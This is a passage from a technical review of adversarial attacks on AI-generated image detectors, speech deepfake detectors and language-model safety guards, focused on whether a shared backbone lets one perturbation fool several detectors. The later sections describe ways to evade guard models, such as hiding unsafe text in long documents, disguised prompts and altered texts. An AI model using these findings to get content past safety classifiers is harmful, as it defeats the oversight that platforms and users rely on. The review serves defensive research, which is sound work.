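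Detectors that were more accurate to begin with generally kept more of their accuracy. FakeVLM and SIDA still detected between a quarter and two fifths of fully generated or mixed fakes, while LEGION detected almost none. Each detector was tested on its own benchmark, so differences in image difficulty may explain part of this pattern. But the pattern is consistent with the suspicion that the mediocre detectors built by Musso and colleagues were easier to fool than good ones would be.

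In each of 14 subsets of fakes from GANs and diffusion models, LEGION detected at most 1.2% of the perturbed images, though it had detected at least 70% of each subset before the attack. The attack evidently doesn't depend on removing the traces of one particular generator.

SIDA and FakeVLM also produce written explanations of their verdicts, but these don't give a human moderator an independent check because they draw on the same CLIP features as the verdicts. In the examples that Li and colleagues show, the explanations changed along with the verdicts. SIDA's explanation for a generated picture of a clock mentioned physically incorrect reflections before the attack, but described the light as physically accurate afterward.

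The study does not show how much fine-tuning matters. It lists the type and input size of each of the six detectors' backbones, but not whether the builders froze or adapted them. Musso and colleagues tested only frozen backbones and left fully fine-tuned detectors to future work.

### Why the direction of the shift matters

Arakelyan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used undirected attacks, which push an image's features away from where they started in no particular direction. These attacks worked well in general image recognition but much less well when the two 2026 studies tried them on detectors.

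Musso and colleagues used the undirected attack of Arakelyan and colleagues as a baseline. It succeeded on 50% of images against the CLIP detector, 51% against Swin and 28% against DINOv2. The AUROC fell to 54% for CLIP and 47% for Swin, which is about what guessing would give. The undirected attack therefore made these two detectors useless, but it gave someone who needed one particular fake to pass only an even chance, while the directed attack made success almost certain.

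Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on four of their detectors. They perturbed both photographs and AI-generated images, which helps show where the perturbations moved the features.

| Detector | Fakes caught: no attack | Fakes caught: undirected | Fakes caught: directed | Photographs accepted: no attack | Photographs accepted: undirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA, edited photographs | 93.7% | 62.6% | 10.0% | 95.3% | 78.4% |
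| LEGION | 74.7% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 98.8% | 88.2% |
| FakeVLM | 99.3% | 80.7% | 37.6% | 97.3% | 77.3% |
| Effort | 90.8% | 91.4% | 9.4% | 67.2% | 41.1% |

The undirected attack did not help hide fakes from the Effort detector, which caught slightly more of them than before. Effort also flagged 59% of the perturbed genuine photographs as fake, up from 33%, so the perturbation evidently moved many images towards the "fake" classification. The same attack would suit someone who wanted a platform to reject genuine photographs.

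Part of the explanation is that a detector has only two classes, so a shift in a random direction is as likely to make a fake look more fake as less. Another part is probably that CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions, so its features mostly represent what a picture contains. The largest shift an attacker can cause may therefore change how CLIP represents the objects in the picture while barely changing the features that a head uses to tell real from fake. Li and colleagues suggest that if a perturbation distorts the features in an unusual way, a detector may treat the distortion itself as a sign of a fake.

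In an intermediate version of the attack, Musso and colleagues trained one linear layer on top of the public backbone and optimised the perturbation in that layer's output instead of in the raw features. Success against the CLIP detector rose from 50% to 83%, which supports the point about which features matter. Once training has separated real and fake images into two groups, moving an image away from its own group tends to bring it closer to the other. Their full attack, which explicitly targets the other group, raised success to 100%.

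For the same reason, even a crude direction produced most of the attack's effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced their detailed descriptions of real and fake images with generic labels, Effort detected 12.9% of fakes and LEGION 3.5%, not far above their detection rates under the full attack.

Some detectors are vulnerable without any such guidance. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that have no trained head and rely on a public autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses pictures and restores them. An autoencoder usually restores images from its own generator more accurately than photographs, so the detectors label an image as real when the restored copy differs a lot from the original. Almost anything that makes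 an image harder to restore makes it look more real, so simply disturbing the autoencoder's internal representation tends to help the attacker.

### How much the shared backbone contributes

A perturbation that fools a CLIP detector might fool any detector, so its success doesn't by itself prove that the shared backbone was responsible. Researchers also need to try the same perturbation on detectors with other backbones.

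Li and colleagues included no such control, since all six of their detectors use a CLIP-type model. AIDE comes closest, because its backbone has a different network design and different weights from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. If the perturbations for AIDE came from OpenAI's model, its fall from 96.5% to 14.2% would mean the attack works across the CLIP family. But Li and colleagues don't specify which CLIP model they used as the surrogate for AIDE.

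Musso and colleagues did run the comparison. They made perturbations on each of their three backbones and tested them on all three detectors.

| Perturbation made on | Success against CLIP detector | Success against Swin detector | Success against DINOv2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | about 56% | 8–10% |
| Swin | about 56% | 99% | 8–10% |
| DINOv2 | 31% | 28% | 56% |

Every detector was most vulnerable to perturbations made on its own backbone, by at least 43 percentage points. This is the best direct evidence that the backbone matters. However, an attacker who mistook CLIP for Swin, or Swin for CLIP, would still get 56% of the images through.

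The researchers suggest that CLIP and Swin have similar training objectives, but this is hard to reconcile with their own description of CLIP as learning from image–text pairs and Swin from labelled images. Some of the transfer may instead come from the training data, because all the detectors and the attacker's substitute heads learned from the same real and fake images.

DINOv2's row and column also differ. Perturbations made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time, but those made on CLIP fooled the DINOv2 detector at most 10% of the time. In the linear approximation by Demontis and colleagues, transfer depends on how closely the two models' gradients align and how large the target's gradient is. Alignment is the same in both directions, so the difference probably reflects how sensitive each target is. A builder who moves from CLIP to DINOv2 may benefit from both a less sensitive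 detector and a less common backbone.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the effect of the backbone from that of the training data. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated and generated faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of fakes. They attacked each detector with AutoAttack, a standard robustness test, and CW-EOT, which makes perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and noise. They then tested each detector's perturbations on the other 59.

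The researchers compared pairs of detectors that differed in only one of these respects. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose when the surrogate and target shared that characteristic.

| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |

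Mamede and colleagues use "backbone" to mean the network design, so two detectors can share a backbone but differ in pretraining. In 50 of the 90 matched comparisons behind the table's top row, the detectors had started from different weights. Detectors built on one downloaded model share both the design and the pretraining, so the effect of sharing both, which the table doesn't give, is probably larger than either figure alone.

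The CW-EOT results support the suspicion about training data. Training detectors on the same fake images raised this attack's success more than giving them the same network design did. A platform that replaces its backbone but retrains the detector on the same public dataset may keep much of its exposure.

Success rates in this study were far lower than in the one by Musso and colleagues. With AutoAttack, attacks between detectors of the same design succeeded 21% to 32% of the time on average, compared with 99% or more on frozen CLIP and Swin. The most likely reason is fine-tuning, which gave each of the 60 detectors its own altered weights. The attacks were also crafted on a complete surrogate detector instead of the public backbone alone. None of the 60 detectors used CLIP or DINO, and many were weak outside the kind of fake they had trained on. Those that specialised in one kind had an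 average AUROC of 93.1% on it, while the average for all 60 on a mixture of kinds was 75.3%.

The study also qualifies the idea of a single point of failure. Averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time and CW-EOT 19.5%. But Mamede and colleagues also considered an attacker who could try every surrogate except those that had the target's network design or had trained on all of its fakes. For 64.5% of fakes, at least one perturbed version of the image succeeded.

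That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes the attacker can tell which version works. The rules leave 30 or 40 surrogates for each target, so two attacks produce 60 or 80 versions of every fake. A platform could notice someone uploading so many near-identical images, but an attacker with enough attempts doesn't need the target's backbone.

In an older study, surrogates built on other backbones also worked well against most detectors, but two detectors with frozen backbones largely resisted them. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) changed the content of generated faces, such as the expression, instead of adding noise. They guided the changes with surrogate detectors built on three public backbones. The most effective surrogate used a CLIP model and caused five of eight published detectors to lose more than 70% of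 their recall, the share of fakes a detector catches. UnivFD, which uses a different CLIP model, lost only 12.5% with that surrogate and less than 5% with the two surrogates unrelated to CLIP. A similar detector that the researchers built on an OpenCLIP ConvNeXt backbone lost less than 0.5% with each surrogate.

The researchers couldn't build a surrogate on that last backbone because of incompatible software, so nobody tested the detector against an attacker who knew its backbone. AIDE, which uses a backbone from the same family, lost most of its accuracy when Li and colleagues attacked it. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a detector that resists attacks built on unrelated surrogates could still be vulnerable to attacks built on its own backbone.

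Abdullah and colleagues also found that two detectors with the same kind of backbone can react very differently. DE-FAKE uses CLIP too, but its recall fell by 76% to 80%. It combines CLIP's image features with features from an automatically generated caption, and the researchers suspect that the text features made it fragile. A detector's design can therefore add weaknesses to those it inherits from its backbone.

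### Whether the same images defeat several detectors at once

Separate success rates don't reveal the joint miss rate, which is what matters to a platform with several detectors.

Musso and colleagues varied the depth of the head and came close to measuring how often an image that fools one detector also fools others with the same backbone. Their perturbations don't depend on the target's head, so the same images can be used against all three CLIP detectors, and the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against each. Very few images could therefore have fooled one detector without fooling the others. However, three heads of different depth trained on the same data are about as similar as separate detectors can be.

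Li and colleagues mostly tested each detector on its own benchmark, so their results don't say whether one image would defeat all six. Effort and Forensics Adapter are an exception, because both faced the same collection of face datasets. The perturbation is computed on CLIP with no reference to the detector, so one perturbed copy of each fake can serve against both. Under the full-strength attack, Effort missed 90.6% of fakes and Forensics Adapter missed 94.4%. Even if their misses overlapped as little as possible, both must have missed at least

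90.6% + 94.4% − 100% = 85.0%

of the fakes, provided they received the same perturbed copies. Before the attack, the joint miss rate can't have been higher than 9.2%, the share that Effort missed alone. A platform that ran both detectors for safety would have gone from missing at most one fake in eleven to missing more than five in six. The study doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the accuracies.

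In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) perturbed 24,000 real and generated images, each to fool seven detectors at once, three of them built on CLIP. They then tested other detectors on these images, including linear heads on two versions of DINO, and all of them performed worse. Because the perturbations came from several kinds of model, the experiment doesn't isolate CLIP's contribution to the drop, but it does show that detectors with different backbones can be vulnerable to the same images. Mavali and colleagues object that the perturbations are large enough to degrade image quality, which would make them easier for people to notice.

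Detectors that rely on a public autoencoder instead of a shared backbone have a similar weakness. Demchenko and colleagues gave the same perturbed images to three of these detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. All three generally fell to an AUROC of 50% or less, even with fairly small perturbations. The attack also worked when the detectors used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. The test used only 300 generated images and 100 photographs, and the AUROCs don't show how many images got past all three detectors.

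Besides the autoencoder, RDD can use a score that measures how well the generator's diffusion model can restore the image's compressed form. On 100 Midjourney images, this score was close to useless before the attack but became more useful as the perturbations grew. Adding it made the complete detector harder to fool, especially with perturbations aimed at the autoencoder's internal representation. A second signal can evidently help even when it comes from the same image generator, if the attack affects it differently.

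### Attacks after compression and blur

Musso and colleagues included compression among the random changes to their training images, but they measured their near-perfect success rates on images that weren't processed after the attack. Platforms usually compress and resize uploads. Eddoubi and colleagues also saved their images without lossy compression, to measure the worst case.

Li and colleagues tested JPEG compression and blur on four of their detectors. The attack remained about as effective under compression, even when they halved the JPEG quality setting. Blur made little difference for most of the detectors. The attack reduced Effort's accuracy less under strong blur, but the blur had already made Effort unreliable on ordinary photographs, so it had less accuracy to lose.

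They left out AIDE and FakeVLM because both tended to give every distorted image the same label, attacked or not. Their accuracies of 14.2% and 37.6% therefore apply only to unprocessed files. On a platform that compresses uploads heavily, these detectors might fail even without an attack.

Demchenko and colleagues found that light compression slightly reduced the attack's effect on the autoencoder-based detectors, while stronger compression hurt the detectors more than it helped. Mavali and colleagues simulated the harsher processing an image may undergo on social media. Their strongest attack still lowered the average AUROC of four detectors to 28.2%, compared with 66.6% for images that were processed but not attacked.

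## Speech deepfake detectors and language-model safety classifiers

The evidence for speech deepfake detectors and language-model safety classifiers is thinner than for image detectors, and much of it concerns detectors that fail together without sharing a backbone. Few experiments on speech detectors isolate the effect of a shared backbone, as some image experiments did. Builders of safety classifiers usually fine-tune the public base model, which weakens the classifier's link to it.

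### How a speech front-end feeds the classifier

Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, describe the standard design. The front-end (the backbone) turns a recording into a series of vectors h₁, …, h_T, one for each short stretch of sound. The detector averages them into a single vector,

h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_T) / T

and a linear head computes the score from h̄. If a perturbation moves each vector h_t by d_t, the score changes by w·(d₁ + … + d_T)/T, where w stands for the head's weights. The attacker has to shift the average, so a disturbance that reaches only a tenth of the vectors has a tenth of the effect it would have if it reached them all. In practice, a front-end such as wav2vec 2.0 uses the surrounding sound to compute each vector, and a local disturbance spreads.

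Some systems with a frozen front-end blend the outputs of all its layers, using weights trained together with the head. An outsider who downloads the front-end doesn't know which layers count most, but an early study suggests that this offers little protection. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, built systems for nine speech tasks on frozen copies of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Their attack weighted every layer equally and pushed the blended features away from their original values, regardless of the task.

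The table shows accuracy under attack on four of the tasks. Before the attack, the systems got every test recording right.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0 system, perturbation from wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 system, perturbation from HuBERT | HuBERT system, perturbation from HuBERT | HuBERT system, perturbation from wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a spoken command's intent | 55.7% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 98.3% |
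| Spotting keywords | 65.7% | 91.0% | 64.3% | 96.7% |
| Identifying the speaker | 81.3% | 87.7% | 76.3% | 93.7% |
| Verifying the speaker | 91.7% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 96.7% |

Perturbations did far more damage when they came from the target's own front-end, as in the image experiments. Those from the other front-end still did somewhat more damage than random noise of the same strength. The random noise left accuracy on these tasks at 93.7% or higher.

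Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed person, is the closest of the four tasks to deepfake detection because both have only two possible answers. Its accuracy also fell least. Undirected attacks were also less effective against two-class image detectors, so the steep drops for intents and keywords probably overstate how much this attack would harm a deepfake detector. A directed attack might do much more harm, but Wu and colleagues didn't try one, and none of their nine tasks was deepfake detection.

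Robustness research on these front-ends has mostly covered the same tasks. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) tests frozen wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM with linear heads. This set-up is very close to a simple deepfake detector, but the heads recognise keywords, intents, speakers and emotions. It is also unclear which front-end makes the better surrogate. In 2021 tests, perturbations made on HuBERT harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than the reverse on most tasks. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found the opposite in speech recognition, where perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 gave HuBERT an average word error rate of 11.3%, compared with 8.4% in the other direction.

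### Transfer between speech detectors

Researchers have known for some years that perturbations made to fool one deepfake speech detector can also fool another. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) concluded that attacks severely threaten such detectors, both when the attacker has full knowledge of the target and when the perturbation comes from a different model. According to Kayhan and Yan's *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a 2025 paper by Farooq and colleagues showed that the weakness affects more than one detector architecture.

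Attack transfer between different detectors doesn't show how much a shared front-end would help attackers, but two results suggest it would help somewhat. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) attributes failed transfers between audio deepfake detectors to their feature extraction, which should be less of an obstacle if attacker and target extract features with the same model. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) reports that perturbations made only on WavLM models transferred poorly to a wav2vec front-end in tests on fake singing, although the transfer rate was still 57%.

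Detectors can miss the same fakes even when the audio has not been perturbed. *FoeGlass* (2026) found that synthetic speech selected for getting past one detector was, in nearly all cases, also more likely than ordinary synthetic speech to get past another. The effect was smaller when the second detector's training data included speech from the same generator.

### Different front-ends with the same weak spots

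*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) tested frozen HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM detectors under 24 signal distortions. Their average equal error rates were close, at 12.8%, 13.4% and 14.8%. All three performed well under mild resampling and worst under noise, coarse quantisation (rounding the signal to fewer levels) and the removal of lower frequencies. But removing the lower frequencies raised WavLM's error rate to 71%, worse than guessing, while HuBERT's highest error rate under any distortion was 31%.

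If a platform pairs two of these front-ends, both may therefore be unreliable on the same noisy phone call. However, error rates for whole test sets can't show whether the two detectors miss the same recordings.

Ge and colleagues compared front-ends more closely, using recordings that mix speech with background sound, either of which may be fake. They trained four detectors on the same data. Two are fully fine-tuned speech encoders with linear heads. One of these uses XLS-R, the multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, and the other uses the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The remaining two are versions of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes in sound through a Whisper encoder, fine-tuned with LoRA.

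All four detectors did badly on the same fakes. When only the speech was fake, their equal error rates were between 3% and 10% on two sources of fake speech that also appeared in training, but between 37% and 50% on a podcast-style generator absent from training. The likelier cause is this gap in their shared training data. A shared front-end can't explain the result, because XLS-R and Whisper are separate models with different pretraining. The training-data explanation also fits Cohen and colleagues' theory that every model trained on a dataset may fail on a kind of input the dataset lacks.

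Even here, the joint miss rate is unknown. At the thresholds behind these figures, the XLS-R detector misses 36.7% of the new generator's fakes and the Whisper detector misses 41.4%, so the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 36.7%.

The front-end did affect which evidence the detectors used. Ge and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time from the test recordings. The table gives equal error rates for fake speech over real background sound.

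| Detector | Nothing removed | Lowest tenth of the range removed | Highest tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 21.2% | 32.5% | 22.4% |
| Whisper | 23.2% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio, verdict from a linear head | 23.7% | 25.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio, verdict as a word | 23.3% | 25.6% | 21.3% |

XLS-R depends heavily on the low frequencies of the voice, while the Whisper detector depends more on the highest frequencies. Ge and colleagues conclude that the front-end is the main reason the detectors behave differently. However, the Whisper detector and both Qwen2-Audio detectors have a Whisper encoder, yet in their results, removing the highest frequencies made the Whisper detector worse and the Qwen2-Audio detectors slightly better. Evidently, how a builder adapts the encoder and what they put after it can reverse the effect of a distortion.

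### How much of its base model a guard keeps

Fine-tuning preserves much of a guard's base model. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) compared six guards with their base models by examining attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to draw on. They hid a short unsafe passage in a long harmless text and ranked each model's heads by how strongly they attended to the passage.

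The rank correlation between each guard model and its base model ranged from 0.75 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.96 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Guard V2. Nemotron Guard V2 is a LoRA adaptation of Llama 3.1, so its high correlation fits the finding by Pulfer and colleagues that LoRA changes an image backbone's behaviour only a little. Chen and colleagues list Llama Guard 3's base as the plain Llama 3.1 but compared the guard with the instruction-tuned version, which may partly explain its lower correlation.

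Fine-tuning mainly strengthened heads that already picked out the passage. The most attentive 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of the attention in the guards than in the base models. An attacker who studies the base model would therefore learn something about what a guard attends to. These results don't show whether two guards with the same base also reach the same wrong verdicts, but the same study provides a way to check.

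### Whether failures follow the base model

Chen and colleagues tested 13 guards, two of them at two levels of strictness, on unsafe texts surrounded by harmless Wikipedia articles. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe texts the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Every guard got worse, whatever its base model. Most of the loss came from dilution, since the share caught fell by only 18 points on average when the researchers filled the same length with repeated copies of the unsafe text. Builders train and test guards almost entirely on short texts, so this is another weakness detectors can share without sharing a backbone.

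Chen and colleagues sorted most of the guards into five types by how they failed. Their list of base models shows whether guards built on related models fell into the same type.

| Behaviour on long texts | Guard models | Base models, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Catches almost nothing | WildGuard, ShieldGemma | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 |
| Often gives no valid verdict | Nemotron Guard V3, WildGuard | Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B |
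| Overlooks unsafe text in the middle | Nemotron Reasoning, GuardReasoner, YuFeng-XGuard | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 |
| Declines unequally on prompts and responses | Qwen3Guard-Stream, Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3, Llama 4 |
| Holds up comparatively well | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, PolyGuard | gpt-oss, Qwen2.5 |

No type contains two guards with the same base. The two Qwen3 guards in the table fall into different types, and so do the two Llama 3.1 guards. This is weak evidence against the idea that guards inherit their way of failing from their base. The researchers based the types on their own reading of five measurements and left three guards out, and each type has so few models that guards with the same base could fall into different types by chance.

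The recall figures support the same conclusion. On the longest texts, the four guards with a Llama 3.1 base caught between 14.5% (Llama Guard 3) and 44.5% (GuardReasoner) of unsafe content, so they can't all be making the same mistakes. They can still share many. Llama Guard 3 missed 85.5% of the unsafe texts and GuardReasoner missed 55.5%, so at least 41% of the texts must have been missed by both.

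WildGuard and ShieldGemma have different base models, but both missed nearly all unsafe texts at the greatest length. WildGuard caught 0.09% of them and ShieldGemma caught none. ShieldGemma labeled every text safe, while about 40% of WildGuard's outputs weren't valid verdicts, which the study counted as errors. An operator who treated invalid outputs as alarms would catch some of the unsafe texts WildGuard missed. Chen and colleagues mention the limit on how much text a guard can take in as one possible cause of such failures. The base model usually determines that limit, so it may contribute to them.

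*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on material of ordinary length: prompts, the reasoning that chat models write before answering, and the final answers. Guards built on Qwen models generally scored higher than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. The base model may explain the difference, but many of the Qwen guards are also newer and learned from far more examples. PolyGuard was trained on 1.91 million examples, compared with 10,500 for ShieldGemma.

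Comparing guards built on the same base model helps a little to separate the two explanations. Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B both come from Qwen3-8B. Their F1 scores are almost identical on prompts (88.4% and 88.3%) but differ on written reasoning (75.7% and 84.3%). Wu and colleagues suggest that YuFeng-XGuard's training set, which was more than twice as large, may explain the difference, though they note that data quality and fine-tuning details could also matter.

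### Misses that guards with different bases share

The clearest joint failure in the *TRACE* results involves one kind of disguised prompt. None of the 18 guards reached an F1 score above 56% on these prompts or on the reasoning and answers that followed. Llama Guard 1, WildGuard and Octopus scored exactly zero on the prompts, meaning they caught no unsafe ones. Their joint miss rate was therefore 100%, even though they are built on different models (Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5).

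Guards also share gaps in the subjects they cover. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard, tested 19 guards against the published rules of platforms, professions and regulators. On Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 score was 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for misrepresenting one's identity. For the second average to be that low, most of the guards must be weak in that category, whatever their base model. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have neglected some risks, which would make it a gap in the training data.

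The guards differed more under deliberate attack. Kang and colleagues altered unsafe texts that five leading guards had all flagged, and found average attack success rates from 19.8% against WildGuard to 92.8% against IBM's Granite Guardian. If all five guards received the same altered texts, at most 19.8% got past all of them. A platform that used WildGuard alongside the others would still have caught most of the altered texts, which suggests that the guards do not all share a single flaw. But WildGuard is also one of the two models that collapsed on long texts, so no guard in these studies is reliable on every kind of input.

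Many evaluations report only each guard's own miss rate. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards from different developers on 13 datasets. On average, Granite Guardian missed 59% of unsafe inputs, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 49% and Qwen3Guard 46%. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same unsafe input about 13% of the time. But the separate rates are consistent with any figure from zero to 46%, so they do little to help an operator decide whether a second or third guard is worth adding.

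### Harmless content that every platform blocks

Detectors can also share false alarms. If several platforms use guards that misread medical language, for example, a person's harmless medical question may be blocked on all of them, much as some applicants in the hiring simulation were rejected by every firm.

In the tests by Faulkner and colleagues, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 10% of harmless inputs, Qwen3Guard 7% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 6%. If the false alarms overlapped as much as possible, all three guards would block the same 6% of harmless inputs, and at least one would block 10%. If the false alarms didn't overlap at all, no harmless input would be blocked by all three, but 23% would be blocked by at least one. Overlap would therefore be better for a platform that rejects whatever any of its guards flags, but worse for a user who can turn to another platform.

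Some guards block too much harmless content and others miss too much unsafe content, and even related guards can differ in this way. In the *TRACE* tests, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 blocked far too much harmless content, while Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 mainly erred by letting unsafe content through. The same guard can also err differently from one test to another. On the shortest texts used by Chen and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma passed 96% of harmless texts and caught only 41% of unsafe ones, the reverse of its behaviour on *TRACE*. The difference may come from the test material, or from the instructions and threshold used.

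An attacker can also cause false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made guards for images and text reject harmless pictures up to 84% of the time. Their attacker has full access to each guard, so the result doesn't show whether every guard would block the same altered picture.

### Detectors that read the chat model itself

A probe such as HERALD uses the chat model whose prompts it checks as its backbone, so anything that distorts the model's representation of a prompt also distorts the probe's input. If two companies run the same open-weight chat model with their own probes, those probes share a backbone, just as two image detectors built on the same frozen copy of CLIP do.

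Relying on the chat model's internal state has an advantage. The model has to understand a harmful request to carry it out, so a prompt that works probably leaves some trace in that state, whereas a separate guard may fail to understand a prompt that the chat model can follow. The argument against this dependence is that a check should not rely on what it checks. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for keeping a robot's safety layer outside its foundation model, so that the model's uncertainty doesn't affect safety.

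A guard model can be built from the same base model as the chatbot it monitors. Qwen3Guard-8B and one of the chat models in *TRACE* both come from Qwen3-8B, and the benchmark compares text written by Qwen3 models with text written by Gemma 4 models. If the shared base model weakened the guard, it should score lower on the Qwen3 text, but its F1 scores on final answers were 83.7% for Qwen3 and 83.6% for Gemma 4. The larger version of ShieldGemma scored lower on text from related models, with 51.2% on Gemma 4 answers and 62.0% on Qwen3 answers. However, Llama Guard 2, which is not based on Gemma, showed a similar gap, so the Gemma 4 answers may simply have been harder for some guards to judge.

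## Whether mixing different backbones protects a set of detectors

To avoid depending on one backbone, a platform can run several detectors built on different ones. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines their outputs and on whether one perturbation can fool them all.

### The rule that combines the verdicts

The most cautious rule flags an item if any detector flags it. A fake then has to get past every detector, so the share of fakes that escape is the joint miss rate. The drawback is that false alarms add up. If three detectors each flag 1% of genuine photographs, and their false alarms are independent, at least one of them flags

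1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

of genuine photographs. For a platform that receives a million genuine photographs a day, that means nearly 30,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. To get back to 10,000, the platform would have to raise the thresholds until each detector flags only about 0.33% of genuine photographs. Each detector would then miss more fakes. The fakes it still caught would also score closer to its threshold, so smaller perturbations would get them through.

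A majority vote flags an item if at least two of the three detectors do, and a unanimity rule requires all three. A platform can also average the scores and compare the average with one threshold. The table compares these rules for three independent detectors that each flag 1% of genuine photographs and miss 10% of fakes.

The last two columns give the length of the perturbation an attacker needs, using the same linear approximation as before. A length of 1 is just enough to fool one ordinary detector. The calculation assumes that a fake scores equally far above every detector's threshold, and that the pixel changes that most affect one detector don't affect the others.

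| Rule | Genuine photographs flagged | Fakes missed without an attack | Perturbation needed, equally sensitive detectors | Perturbation needed, one detector ten times as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags | 2.97% | 0.1% | 1.73 | 1.42 |
| Average score is above the threshold | depends on the scores | depends on the scores | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| Majority flags | 0.03% | 2.8% | 1.41 | 1.00 |
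| All detectors flag | 0.0001% | 27.1% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Averaging the detectors' scores is as hard to attack as the any-flag rule when the detectors are equally sensitive, but much easier to attack when one is fragile. The attacker can push the fragile detector's score low enough to outweigh the other two. A platform can limit this by converting each score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging. If two detectors score a fake at 0.9 and the attacker pushes the third to 0, the average is 0.6, still above a threshold of 0.5.

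Even in this ideal case, three different detectors make the attacker's perturbation only 1.73 times (√3) as long. If equally sensitive detectors all responded to the same pixel changes, the figure would be 1.00 under every rule. The any-flag rule would then cause extra false alarms without making the attack any harder.

The any-flag rule also makes it easiest for someone to get a platform to reject a genuine photograph, since they need to trigger only one detector.

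### Convolutional and CLIP detectors rely on different frequencies

De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how well perturbations transfer between types of backbone, in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*. They trained eight detectors on the same real and generated images. Four were convolutional networks (three versions of ResNet50 and one ConvNeXt), and four used CLIP-type models (two frozen and two fully fine-tuned).

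White-box attacks that computed a separate perturbation for each image succeeded 100% of the time against all eight detectors, at both strengths tested. Perturbations from a detector of the other type succeeded less than 46% of the time at the weaker strength and less than 64% at the stronger one.

The transfer also differed by direction. Perturbations from CLIP detectors could make fakes look real to the convolutional detectors. Perturbations from convolutional detectors mainly made real photographs look fake to the CLIP detectors, and only at strengths that noticeably degraded the image. An attacker with a single surrogate who wants to hide a fake from both types would therefore do better with a CLIP model.

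De Rosa and colleagues attribute the limited transfer to the two types of detector using different image frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as sharp edges and grain. Perturbations against the convolutional detectors were strongest at medium and high frequencies, and those against the CLIP detectors at medium and low ones. CLIP's image models split a picture into square blocks 14 or 16 pixels wide before processing it, which left a regular cross-shaped pattern in the perturbations' frequencies.

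To check this explanation, they removed the high frequencies from the test images and compared one detector of each type. The CLIP detector performed best when the filter kept only frequencies up to 0.2 on the study's scale. The convolutional detector needed frequencies up to 0.3 to reach a similar level, so it relied heavily on the band between 0.2 and 0.3, which the CLIP detector did not need. This difference would also explain the group's earlier finding that passing a fake through an autoencoder is very effective against convolutional detectors but barely affects CLIP detectors, since the autoencoder mainly alters high frequencies.

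The backbone's name predicted these differences poorly. Two of the ResNet50 detectors and the ConvNeXt detector leave out an early step that shrinks the image. Perturbations transferred very well among these three, but not from them to the remaining ResNet50 detector, which keeps that step. Shrinking an image weakens its high frequencies before they reach the later layers, and perturbations against this detector were concentrated at lower frequencies. An operator who paired the ConvNeXt detector with one of the first two ResNet50 detectors would therefore have much the same weakness in both, despite their different backbones.

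Detectors trained on heavily distorted images used a wider range of frequencies than otherwise identical detectors trained on mildly distorted ones. Training every detector to tolerate heavy compression and blur may therefore increase the overlap in the frequencies that different types of detector use, though De Rosa and colleagues didn't test whether this makes perturbations transfer better.

Relying on different frequencies protects a pair of detectors only if the attacker prepares for just one detector. An attacker with a surrogate model of each type can put one perturbation in the fine detail and another in the broad areas, and the two will interfere little with each other.

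### One surrogate compared with several

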